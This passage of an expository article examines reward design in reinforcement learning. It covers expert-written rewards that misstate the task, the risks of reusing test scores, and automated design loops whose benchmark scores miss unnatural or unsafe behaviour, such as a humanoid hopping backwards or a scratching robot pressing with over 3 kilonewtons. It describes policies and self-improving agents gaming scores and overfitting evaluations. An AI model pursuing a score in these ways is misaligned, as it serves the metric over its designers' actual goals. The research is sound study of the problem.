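Neither measure applies the full definition. The researchers excluded the algorithm and settings each participant had used, so they did not check whether the final reward had beaten the rejected ones with that algorithm and those settings. A participant who simply chose a poor reward would count as having overfit it. The bonus also depended on how the submitted reward performed with the submitted algorithm, so participants had no reason to look for a reward that suited other algorithms.

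### Rewards that misstate the task

In a second test, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, using the participant's own discount factor, so the result did not depend on a learning algorithm's randomness or settings. They then checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1].

Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) passed with the two as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that did not encode the task. Four of the first 12 participants, who worked on a 6×6 grid, passed the harder test. After watching them struggle, the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid, and ten passed.

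Two of the failed rewards show how this happens:

| State | Task metric | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 chose reward values by ranking the four states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and got 1, being both was worst and got −1, and being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty. This ranking is a sensible judgement of how well placed the agent is at a given moment, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. But Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

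A rough calculation from the rules shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty on about 10 of every 11 steps and thirsty on the other one. Its average reward is (10 × 0.3 − 1)/11, or about 0.18 per step.

Now suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that reaches it can eat about ten times before it gets thirsty again. Nine of those steps give a reward of 1 each and the last gives −0.35, for a total of 8.65. The agent then has to walk nine steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, which gives a total reward of −9 and cancels the reward from eating. The journey to the food lowers the total further, because the agent has only a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and each failure means another thirsty walk back. Over the full cycle, the average reward is about −0.08 per step. Drinking for ever therefore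 earns more reward, although the agent never eats and scores zero on the task metric.

The reward of 0.3 for being hungry is smaller than the 1 for being fed and free of thirst, but an agent at the water can collect it on almost every step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts chose rewards by rating how good each state was, and they identify this habit as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only 30% said anything showing they had considered how rewards add up over time. They note that Knox and Stone reported the same habit in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

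Participant 23 was one of those who considered how reward adds up over time. They said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. But their reward function gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when the food and water are far apart.

The spacing between Participant 25's four numbers matters more than the positive sign. All episodes last 200 steps, so subtracting 1 from each number would make every reward zero or negative without changing the best policy. Compared with standing at the water free of thirst, a step of eating earns 0.7 more, while a step of walking thirsty earns 1.3 less. To get the spacing right, a designer has to estimate how many steps of each kind a policy involves, which isn't necessary for ranking the states.

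### How a favourable layout hides the fault

The software chose positions for the food and water each time a participant trained an agent, then kept them fixed throughout that agent's training. Participants could see the task metric, so they should have noticed an agent that never ate, but a faulty reward could still look sound if its trial happened to use an easy layout.

Participant 23's reward worked in the easy layouts. By the same rough arithmetic, staying at the water yields about 0.45 per step under that reward, while going back and forth to eat yields about 0.62 if the food is three steps away but only 0.39 if it is nine. The best policy is therefore the intended one only when the food is close. *LiveTune* (2023), a paper on software for adjusting settings during training, reuses the task and likewise attributes many poor rewards to wrong assumptions about where the food is relative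 to the water.

The food can be in any of four corners and the water in any of the other three, which makes 12 layouts. The food and water are in adjacent corners in eight of these layouts and in opposite corners in four. If a reward fails only when the corners are opposite, a designer who runs one trial has a two-in-three chance of missing the fault. With three trials, the chance is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

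Because of the walls, a given fault may appear in more or fewer than four of the 12 layouts. Booth and colleagues describe the longest trip in the 4×4 grid as nine steps between opposite corners, but any path between opposite corners of that grid has an even number of moves. A nine-step trip must join two neighbouring corners with a wall in the way, so some layouts with neighbouring corners are hard. Three trials would miss a fault 12.5% of the time if it appeared in six layouts, and 58% of the time if it appeared in only two.

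Choosing the reward with the highest score makes a miss much more likely. Even an agent that plays perfectly is fed on about 23% of steps when the food is nine steps away, compared with about 53% when it is three steps away. A reward that happens to be tested on an easy layout can therefore score higher than a better reward tested on a hard one.

Suppose a participant tries four rewards once each, all four would do about equally well in an easy layout, and eight of the 12 layouts are easy. The chance that at least one trial has an easy layout is 1 − (1/3)⁴, or about 99%, and the highest score will probably come from such a trial. An easy layout inflates the score and hides the evidence that the reward is wrong. A single trial chosen at random would therefore fail to reveal the fault 67% of the time, but the highest-scoring trial would fail to reveal it almost every time.

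A participant could have guarded against this by training several agents with the same reward, but had only 55 minutes. On the researchers' computer, a full training run took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and eight and a half with A2C, so there was time for at most six full runs with A2C. Designers with weeks could test a promising reward in every layout, or they could try more rewards once each.

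The study provides little evidence about when designers decide to stop, because every session ended when time ran out and participants could go back to any earlier configuration. The researchers asked afterwards whether the submitted agent met expectations, but they do not report the answers or why anyone stopped changing the reward. The setting is more like picking the best of several trials than stopping at the first good score.

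### What later studies add

Booth and colleagues list their use of a single task as a limitation. They also point out that Hungry Thirsty has an agreed task metric, which many real tasks lack. A toy task could make experts look worse than they are, since they had no experience with it and little time. But its reward has only four numbers to set, and practical rewards often have more.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, tested whether practitioners can recognise a good reward. The researchers showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, drawn mainly from the earlier experts' work. The practitioners could study a domain expert's ranking of 12 example episodes, and were asked which reward function in each pair would better satisfy that expert. To determine the correct answers, the researchers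 trained agents with three algorithms, several learning rates and several amounts of random exploration, so that a reward would not be judged better just because it suited one learner.

When participants saw only the reward functions and the ranked examples, they chose the better reward 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The choices were harder than average because the researchers picked pairs that differed in scale or that ranked states by their immediate appeal. Even so, the result supports the claim that practitioners often misjudge rewards when they judge them only by reading them.

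In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for a different task. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Five practitioners saw the returns that their weights gave to pairs of example flights, and an expert's preference between the flights in each pair. The other six also saw a score for how well the returns agreed with the expert's preferences.

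Agents trained with the first five people's rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so these figures imply that about one of the five rewards worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Agents trained with rewards from the six people who saw the extra score averaged 63%.

This result extends the finding about misstated tasks beyond the grid, although the groups were tiny. The study does not test trial-and-error design, because participants adjusted the weights about 40 to 50 times without training an agent. Feedback from real training might have exposed the worst rewards, or led participants to fit the reward to one learner.

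Experiments with simulated robots also provide some evidence that a reward's value depends on the algorithm. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) asked non-experts to write rewards for robotic tasks. Ordinary PPO often failed with these rewards, but a modified algorithm could match the performance achieved with expert-written ones. The modified algorithm also used the true task reward to limit the harm from badly written rewards, so it had information that the learner usually lacks. In automated reward design, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that many design choices have small or inconclusive effects when researchers move them to new tasks and algorithms.

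These studies give stronger support to the claim that experts misstate tasks than to the claim that trial and error makes them overfit. In a lecture on the work, Knox sketches a graph of the suspected process, without data. With each round of design, performance rises for the algorithm used in testing and eventually falls for others. To test this, researchers would have to retrain agents with every reward in a designer's sequence, using both the designer's learner and several others, and see whether the performance curves separate over the trials. Neither Booth and colleagues nor any of the later studies plotted those curves.

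## The third view: reusing a score does little harm in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused test data for decades, against the advice of textbooks, with surprisingly little harm. Proponents of the third view conclude that designers can keep changing a design and checking the same score without much worry. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and is usually scored by its accuracy on examples kept out of training.

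Textbooks advise researchers to choose between models with a validation set and to use a separate test set only once, to evaluate the chosen model. Many researchers instead test a model, change it and test it again on the same examples. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on the test set as common practice.

### The worst case

Reuse is fairly safe if the researcher picks all the models in advance. Suppose they test k models on the same n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that any one score is wrong by more than ε. Adding up these chances shows that the probability of at least one such error is no more than

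2k·e^(−2nε²).

When models are scored on 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every score falls within a certain margin of that model's true accuracy. The margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million.

The formula no longer applies if the researcher works adaptively, choosing each new model after seeing earlier scores, because the later models then depend on the test examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They made a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked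 the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

By a rough calculation, each of the 500 chosen attributes, used alone, would be right on about 50.6% of the held-out examples by chance, and combining them produces the 13 points. The best of 10,000 models that guess at random would score only about 52%. An analyst who combines many small clues about the test data can therefore overfit far more than one who just picks the highest score.

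Blum and Hardt studied the same danger in *The Ladder* (2015), using Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They observed that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the logarithmic growth for models picked in advance.

### What happened to heavily used tests

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

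The drop could have come from overfitting to the old images, from harder new images or from chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could move a score by only about a point either way. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. If reuse were the cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

In fact they lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models also stayed in almost the same order. On CIFAR-10, the results followed the line

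new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

so a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test improved from about 79% to 88% on the new one. Progress on the old test was real progress, and Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. Correcting this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Overfitting that affected all the models equally could account for some of the rest, since it would not change their ranking.

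Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Kaggle usually splits the test set at random, so a gap between the two scores is unlikely to come from one part being harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

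They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In the four with the most submissions, one of which had over 35,000, public and private scores differed by no more than about a point, even among the top 10% of submissions. Five of the 34 had unusually large average gaps between the two scores. Three of these had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, one had data from only seven people, and in one the public and private parts were not comparable samples.

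Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of mild overfitting. More of the gaps than expected were too large to be explained by chance, especially among the top submissions, but they were still small. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. However, Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, so we can't tell from its record what happens with unlimited trials.

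### Limiting what a designer can learn from the score

One explanation for these results is that researchers use very little of the information in their test scores. Dwork and colleagues give a general argument for why this would help. If what an analyst learns from the held-out data fits into b bits, it can lead them to at most 2ᵇ different models, so they are no worse off than someone who listed all of those models in advance.

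Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this idea to run a leaderboard. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants can't collect small clues from failed submissions, so the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation with AI agents that do machine learning research. Their main theorem concerns a fixed list M of possible descriptions, each of which leads to one model. If errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a validation error within

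√( ln(2|M|/δ) / 2n )

of its true average error. Here |M| is the number of descriptions and n is the number of validation examples. The formula comes from setting the earlier limit, 2k·e^(−2nε²), equal to δ, with k = |M|, and solving for ε.

They applied it to a simpler Ladder that returns one bit at a time:

1. The agent trains a model and submits it.
2. The program measures the model's validation error but does not show it to the agent.
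3. If the error is the lowest so far, the program stores the model as the new best and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "not improved".
4. The run ends after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first. The researchers fix both limits before they start.

The agent learns nothing about the validation data except which submissions were improvements. The first submission always counts as one, because there is no earlier score to beat. The other j − 1 of the first j improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions, so there are at most as many possible histories as ways to choose j − 1 submissions from T − 1. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one model.

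Bertran and colleagues used limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements. They divided a 5% chance of failure equally among the seven, so δ is 0.05/7 for each. With 5,000 validation examples, the calculation is:

| Improvement | Possible histories | ln(2 × histories/δ) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5.6 | √(5.6/10,000), or 2.4 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 22.1 | √(22.1/10,000), or 4.7 points |

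Allowing for nearly 14 million possible models only doubles the margin. If the agent saw its exact accuracy each time, there would be 5,001 possible scores per submission, and the same counting would give a margin of about 21 points after 50 submissions. The argument could then no longer rule out overfitting by 21 points, though an agent that saw exact scores wouldn't necessarily overfit that much.

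### Passing a design on in 32 tokens

The theorem is useful only if good designs can be found with little feedback or described in few words. Bertran and colleagues tested both conditions on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, images and text. Most validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

In one experiment, an "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred designs and saw the full validation score each time. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the design in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or word fragments). A "reproducer" agent then received only the summary, the training data and some starter code. If the explorer's success had depended on quirks of the validation data, the reproducer should have done worse.

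The reproducer usually did about as well as the explorer. With a summary of either 32 or 64 tokens, it came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. At each length, two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. One successful summary for CIFAR-10 named only a standard type of image network, its layer sizes and a few training settings. Reproducers with a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did convey something useful. In a separate test on language modelling, performance held up with 16 tokens and dropped sharply with eight.

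In the other experiment, the explorer received only the one-bit answers from the Ladder. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that received full scores, when both were tested on data that no agent had seen. There were three runs of each kind. On the five classification datasets, the Ladder's validation and held-out accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between designs that differed enough for one bit to show which was better.

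They also tried to make the method fail. They told explorers to maximise validation accuracy and let them read the validation examples. They used smaller validation sets for five of the datasets and also added wrong labels in two of those. They counted a checkpoint as overfit if its validation score was more than 10% better than its held-out score. Of the 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfit. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38, but at only six of the other 64.

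These results are good evidence that the agents did not overfit much in ordinary use, but the 32-token test is less strict than it sounds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the theorem's margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, and it applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. With a 5% tolerance, a reproducer can pass with 85.5% when the explorer scored 90%, so the test could miss a few points of overfitting. The small gaps on held-out data are more direct evidence.

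The stress test was also an easy case to detect, because the explorers overfit by training on the validation examples, which is much cruder than keeping a design that scored well by luck. Another possible weakness, which Bertran and colleagues mention, is that a language model might have memorised some of the validation data before the experiment began. Other agents have done worse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that several methods for self-improving agents overfit the evaluation set they reuse.

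The explanation is also weaker for designers who watch several numbers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines tests that report the best results so far on several criteria. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is about as large as that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as in the general worst case. Someone who tracks a robot's speed, energy use, smoothness and falls gets more useful feedback than a single bit would give, but also more chances to fit the details of the test.

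### When more tuning makes the choice worse

Studies of hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many settings for a learning algorithm, show more harm from reuse. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define overtuning as the true error of the final setting minus the lowest true error among all the settings that held the best validation score at some point in the search. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest improvement in true error that any of those settings made over the first one.

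For example, suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, and a later setting with the best validation score so far has a true error of 15%. If the search then switches to a setting with a slightly better validation score but a true error of 16%, it loses one of the five percentage points it had gained, and relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final setting instead has a true error of 21%, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the designer would have done better to keep the first setting.

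This is a different problem from an inflated score, because the search has found a better setting and then abandoned it.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments. About 60% of searches had no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting by more than a tenth of a point, because relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement is so small. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their searches and had severe cases in more than 15%.

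In one of those two collections, the odds of overtuning were nearly halved when datasets had 5,000 examples instead of 500. Compared with using a single split of the data, the odds were also about 38% lower with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off before the limit of 500 trials.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had shown the same pattern on small datasets. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one. The validation error kept falling, but on average the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

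They also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one setting for how sharply it responded to differences between examples, while the flexible version had a separate setting for every input. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. Yet it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most of the others. On heart disease data with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

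These findings are compatible with the results from ImageNet and Kaggle. Reuse did little harm when the test set had thousands of examples, but considerably more harm when it had a few hundred and there were many settings to adjust.

### Does the reassurance apply to reward design?

One of the eight tasks in Bertran and colleagues' experiments was "reward modelling". The agents trained a model on a fixed set of examples to predict which of two answers people preferred, and the score was the accuracy of the model's predicted probabilities. The task did not involve designing a reward function by trial and error, and no learner then trained on the resulting reward.

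Reward design suits the theory well in one respect, because a reward function is often short. Booth and colleagues' 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty each contained only four numbers. If the score is the share of steps on which the agent is fed, the theorem applies to all 5,196 at once. With 5,000 training runs of each reward function, there is a 95% probability that all the averages would be within 3.5 percentage points of their true values.

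But Booth and colleagues ran each reward only ten times, which gives a margin of 78 points on a 100-point scale, so wide that the scores provide almost no information. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 2,450 runs of each reward. The theorem is pessimistic because it allows for the largest possible noise, and real runs usually vary less. Still, an evaluation with five or ten seeds is much more like one on Cawley and Talbot's small datasets than one on ImageNet.

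What counts as an example depends on what the designer will keep. If the designer will keep the trained agent, each test episode is an example, and a simulator can supply thousands of new ones, so the designer doesn't need to reuse any. If the designer will keep the reward function to train other agents later, each training run is only one example, however many episodes the designer uses to test the resulting agent.

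Experiments on tuning in reinforcement learning support this concern. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* reports that the results of neighbouring settings usually overlap, so a designer can easily pick one that does well on a single seed and poorly on average. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 comparisons of algorithms, each using two randomly chosen environments. The conclusions varied a great deal even with 100 seeds for picking the settings, and varied more with three.

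*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* points out that tuning can cause more overfitting when the settings strongly influence accuracy. Reward functions can have an enormous influence, although the largest differences, as with the button-pressing arm, are easy to tell apart from noise.

The theorem also assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the cases that matter. A designer who tests a reward 5,000 times with one algorithm and one room layout has still sampled only one algorithm and one layout. The drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet images shows how much even small differences between sources can matter.

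Even a very large and representative test measures only the score. With 5,000 test episodes, a designer could measure to within about two percentage points how often a robot arm succeeds at lifting a cube. But if the score counts a violent, jerking lift as a success, an arm that lifts that way will get a high and accurate score.

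## The fourth view: the score itself leaves out part of the goal

On the fourth view, luck and overfitting are lesser problems because designers can reduce both with more testing, but if the score counts the wrong thing, more testing can make the wrong choice more certain.

Suppose one robot arm lifts the cube in 90% of attempts but lifts it too violently in 40%, so only 50% of attempts are acceptable. A second arm lifts the cube in 80% of attempts and does so too violently in 5%, so 75% are acceptable. A designer who tests each arm ten times, picks the one with more lifts, and tosses a coin to settle ties will choose the more violent arm about 73% of the time. With 1,000 attempts each, the designer will choose it almost every time.

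### Automated reward design

Much of the evidence comes from systems that automate the design loop. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built in 2023 around the language model GPT-4, set the pattern:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. Eureka trains a policy with each one and scores it with the task metric.
3. It keeps the reward function with the highest score and summarises how each of its terms changed during training.
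4. The language model uses the summary to write 16 new versions, and the cycle continues for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times for each task, trying up to 400 reward functions per task. Each function got only one training run during the search, so a lucky run could easily decide which one survived. But they trained with the final reward functions five more times, and these outperformed rewards written by experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

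A high task metric did not always mean that people liked the behaviour. The task metric for a simulated humanoid learning to run was forward speed. Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person watched the humanoid and typed comments in place of the numerical summary. They showed videos of both results to 20 students who had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait.

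In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for real robots and explained one cause of the problem. A robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors, so the search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. To counter this, they asked the language model for stable, smooth motion before it wrote any reward functions.

### Fourteen methods in one loop

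*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a program that expresses 14 published methods as different settings of one loop. In most of them, a language model generates reward functions, a learner trains with them, and the method evaluates the results and selects what to revise. Eureka, for example, revises only the top-scoring reward function, while RF-Agent searches a tree of earlier ones. Most of the methods rank reward functions by a score that comes with the environment. Reward Design Agent (RDA) instead uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to judge recordings of the trained agent.

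The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks from four collections:

- Meta-World, in which a robot arm does tabletop jobs such as opening a drawer
- Gym MuJoCo, in which simple simulated bodies hop, swim or balance
- Assistax, in which a robot helps a person with jobs such as eating or scratching an itch
- HumanoidBench, from which they used walking and crawling

Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm within each collection. No published method was best everywhere.

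The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks with five seeds, adding each choice to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. The choices included showing the language model the simulator's code and having it describe its intent along with the reward. Four of the 30 clearly helped. With 95% intervals, chance alone would make about one useless choice in 40 look helpful, so luck is unlikely to explain all four.

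The searches did not work by rediscovering the reward function supplied with each environment. On Meta-World, the average distance between the supplied reward and the best one in each round rose slightly over five rounds. Closeness to the supplied reward did not predict the benchmark score on Meta-World or MuJoCo. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that a reward can serve a goal well without resembling it. A designer therefore can't judge a reward function just by comparing it with the supplied one.

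### How the researchers chose their own method

The researchers then used trial and error to design a better method. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations and scored each by its average success on four Meta-World tasks, mostly with three to five seeds. They used judgement to choose which ones to build on, because the leaders' confidence intervals overlapped. They stopped at the 24th configuration, which they named ERA-U. Its success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The next best configuration beat RDA by 0.15.

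Some of that lead is probably luck. The 24 leads averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and their intervals imply noise of about 0.06. With those figures, the shrinkage formula reduces ERA-U's expected lead to about 0.13. This may reduce it too much, since ERA-U built on earlier successes and trained 40 policies per search, while most of the others trained 24 to 30.

To check the result, the researchers ranked the methods again without the four development tasks, and then without any of the seven tasks they had used during development. ERA-U and ERA-S, a related method that ranks rewards by the environment's score, still took the top two places. The lead should have disappeared if it had come only from luck on the four tasks or from a design that suited only those tasks.

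Four of the remaining 14 tasks had appeared in the test of 30 design choices, so they were not entirely new to ERA-U if those results influenced it. The methods also kept the same language model, so the check can't show whether ERA-U would do as well with another.

The check also can't show whether the scores measure the right thing. ERA-U and ERA-S tied for the highest average score on HumanoidBench's walk, one of the held-out tasks. The score was forward speed as a fraction of 1 metre per second, up to a maximum of 1. A robot that hopped forward at that speed would get full marks for walking. Testing on more tasks can't reveal this fault if their scores also ignore how the robot moves.

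### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each policy completed its task. For 214 clips, they also rated naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched their expectations of how to do the task. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

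The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores. The rank correlation, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when the two rankings are identical. Both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
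| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The Meta-World score had a correlation of 0.78 with the raters' completion ratings. That is close to the most one could expect, since the two raters' own ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips that both saw. An open drawer is easy to see and easy to measure. But even this score leaves out part of the goal, because it counts an episode as a success if the arm completes the task for a single step.

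The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the score was more generous than the raters. It came from the environment's own reward, which for walking, according to *HumanoidBench* (2024), is

reward = head height × upright torso × low motor effort × forward speed.

Each factor is a score of at most 1. The effort factor never falls below 0.8, so even the most strenuous movement lowers the reward by only 20%. No factor measures how the legs move.

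Nine of the 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, rating them 2 or below. Reinforcement learning sometimes finds strange behaviour, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

The handwritten policies are stronger evidence than the nine ratings because they show directly that a robot can earn a high reward without walking or crawling normally. The average completion rating on HumanoidBench was only 0.10, so the raters thought very few of the robots were walking or crawling properly, whatever their scores. Nine unnatural high scorers therefore don't show that a higher score makes behaviour worse.

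On Assistax, the raters' judgements were more generous than the score. The robot would reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. The low correlation may therefore be due more to the raters' mistakes than to faults in the score.

But Assistax also provides the most alarming example of a missing measurement. One scratching robot pressed on the person's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, set the target force at 3 newtons, a thousand times less. When the tool is close to the itch, their reward includes a scratching bonus proportional to

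(v/v\*)e^(−v/v\*) × (f/f\*)e^(−f/f\*),

where v is the tool's speed, f is the contact force, and v\* and f\* are their targets. For a given speed, the bonus is greatest at 3 newtons. It falls to 74% of its maximum at 6 newtons and almost to zero at 30. It is also zero when the robot doesn't touch the arm at all, so the formula treats a crushing force and no contact as equally bad.

The robot also gets up to 1 point per step for being near the itch, while the scratching bonus can't exceed 0.54. So it can crush the arm and still get nearly two-thirds of the maximum from these two terms combined. In the BIRD comparison, Eureka and most of the other methods ranked their Assistax candidates by the reward supplied with the environment.

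The simulated arm is rigid, unlike flesh, so 3 kilonewtons may overstate the force a real person would feel. Even so, no designer would knowingly accept a force that high.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness as automated design methods become stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Of the 75 existing clips that raters considered well completed, only 11 (15%) looked very unnatural.

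### Can designers repair the score by looking?

A natural reply is that designers don't rely on scores alone. Most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had also watched the trained agent. Anyone who saw a robot hopping backwards could add a reward term to stop it. Human judgement can also replace the score. *REvolve* (2024) describes a search that ranks reward functions by people's preferences.

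The best evidence for this reply comes from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RDA. RDA uses a vision-language model to divide an instruction into steps, examine recordings of the trained agent and report which steps went wrong. A language model given only scores would not have this information.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka's reward functions led the humanoid to throw or kick the package. With an early reward function from RDA, the humanoid delivered the package every time but pushed it with its torso, and its behaviour scored 0.30 for alignment with the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands. After this and other revisions, the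 alignment score rose to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower.

These results show that a system can find and repair some faults by looking. However, the alignment ratings came from another vision-language model that watched videos. Both the model that revised the rewards and the one that rated the results could have missed anything the videos didn't show. The repair also relied on more than video, since the model's report on the torso push quoted hand-contact readings from the simulator.

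Contact force is hard to judge by eye, especially when the simulated arm is rigid and shows no dent or bruise. A force reading would immediately show that the scratching robot was pressing too hard, but only if a designer thought to check it. Hinckeldey and colleagues had provided an optional extra reward for keeping the force within a preferred range, by default 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. But this reward only withholds a bonus when the force is too high, and it has no effect on a search that ranks candidates by the task reward alone.

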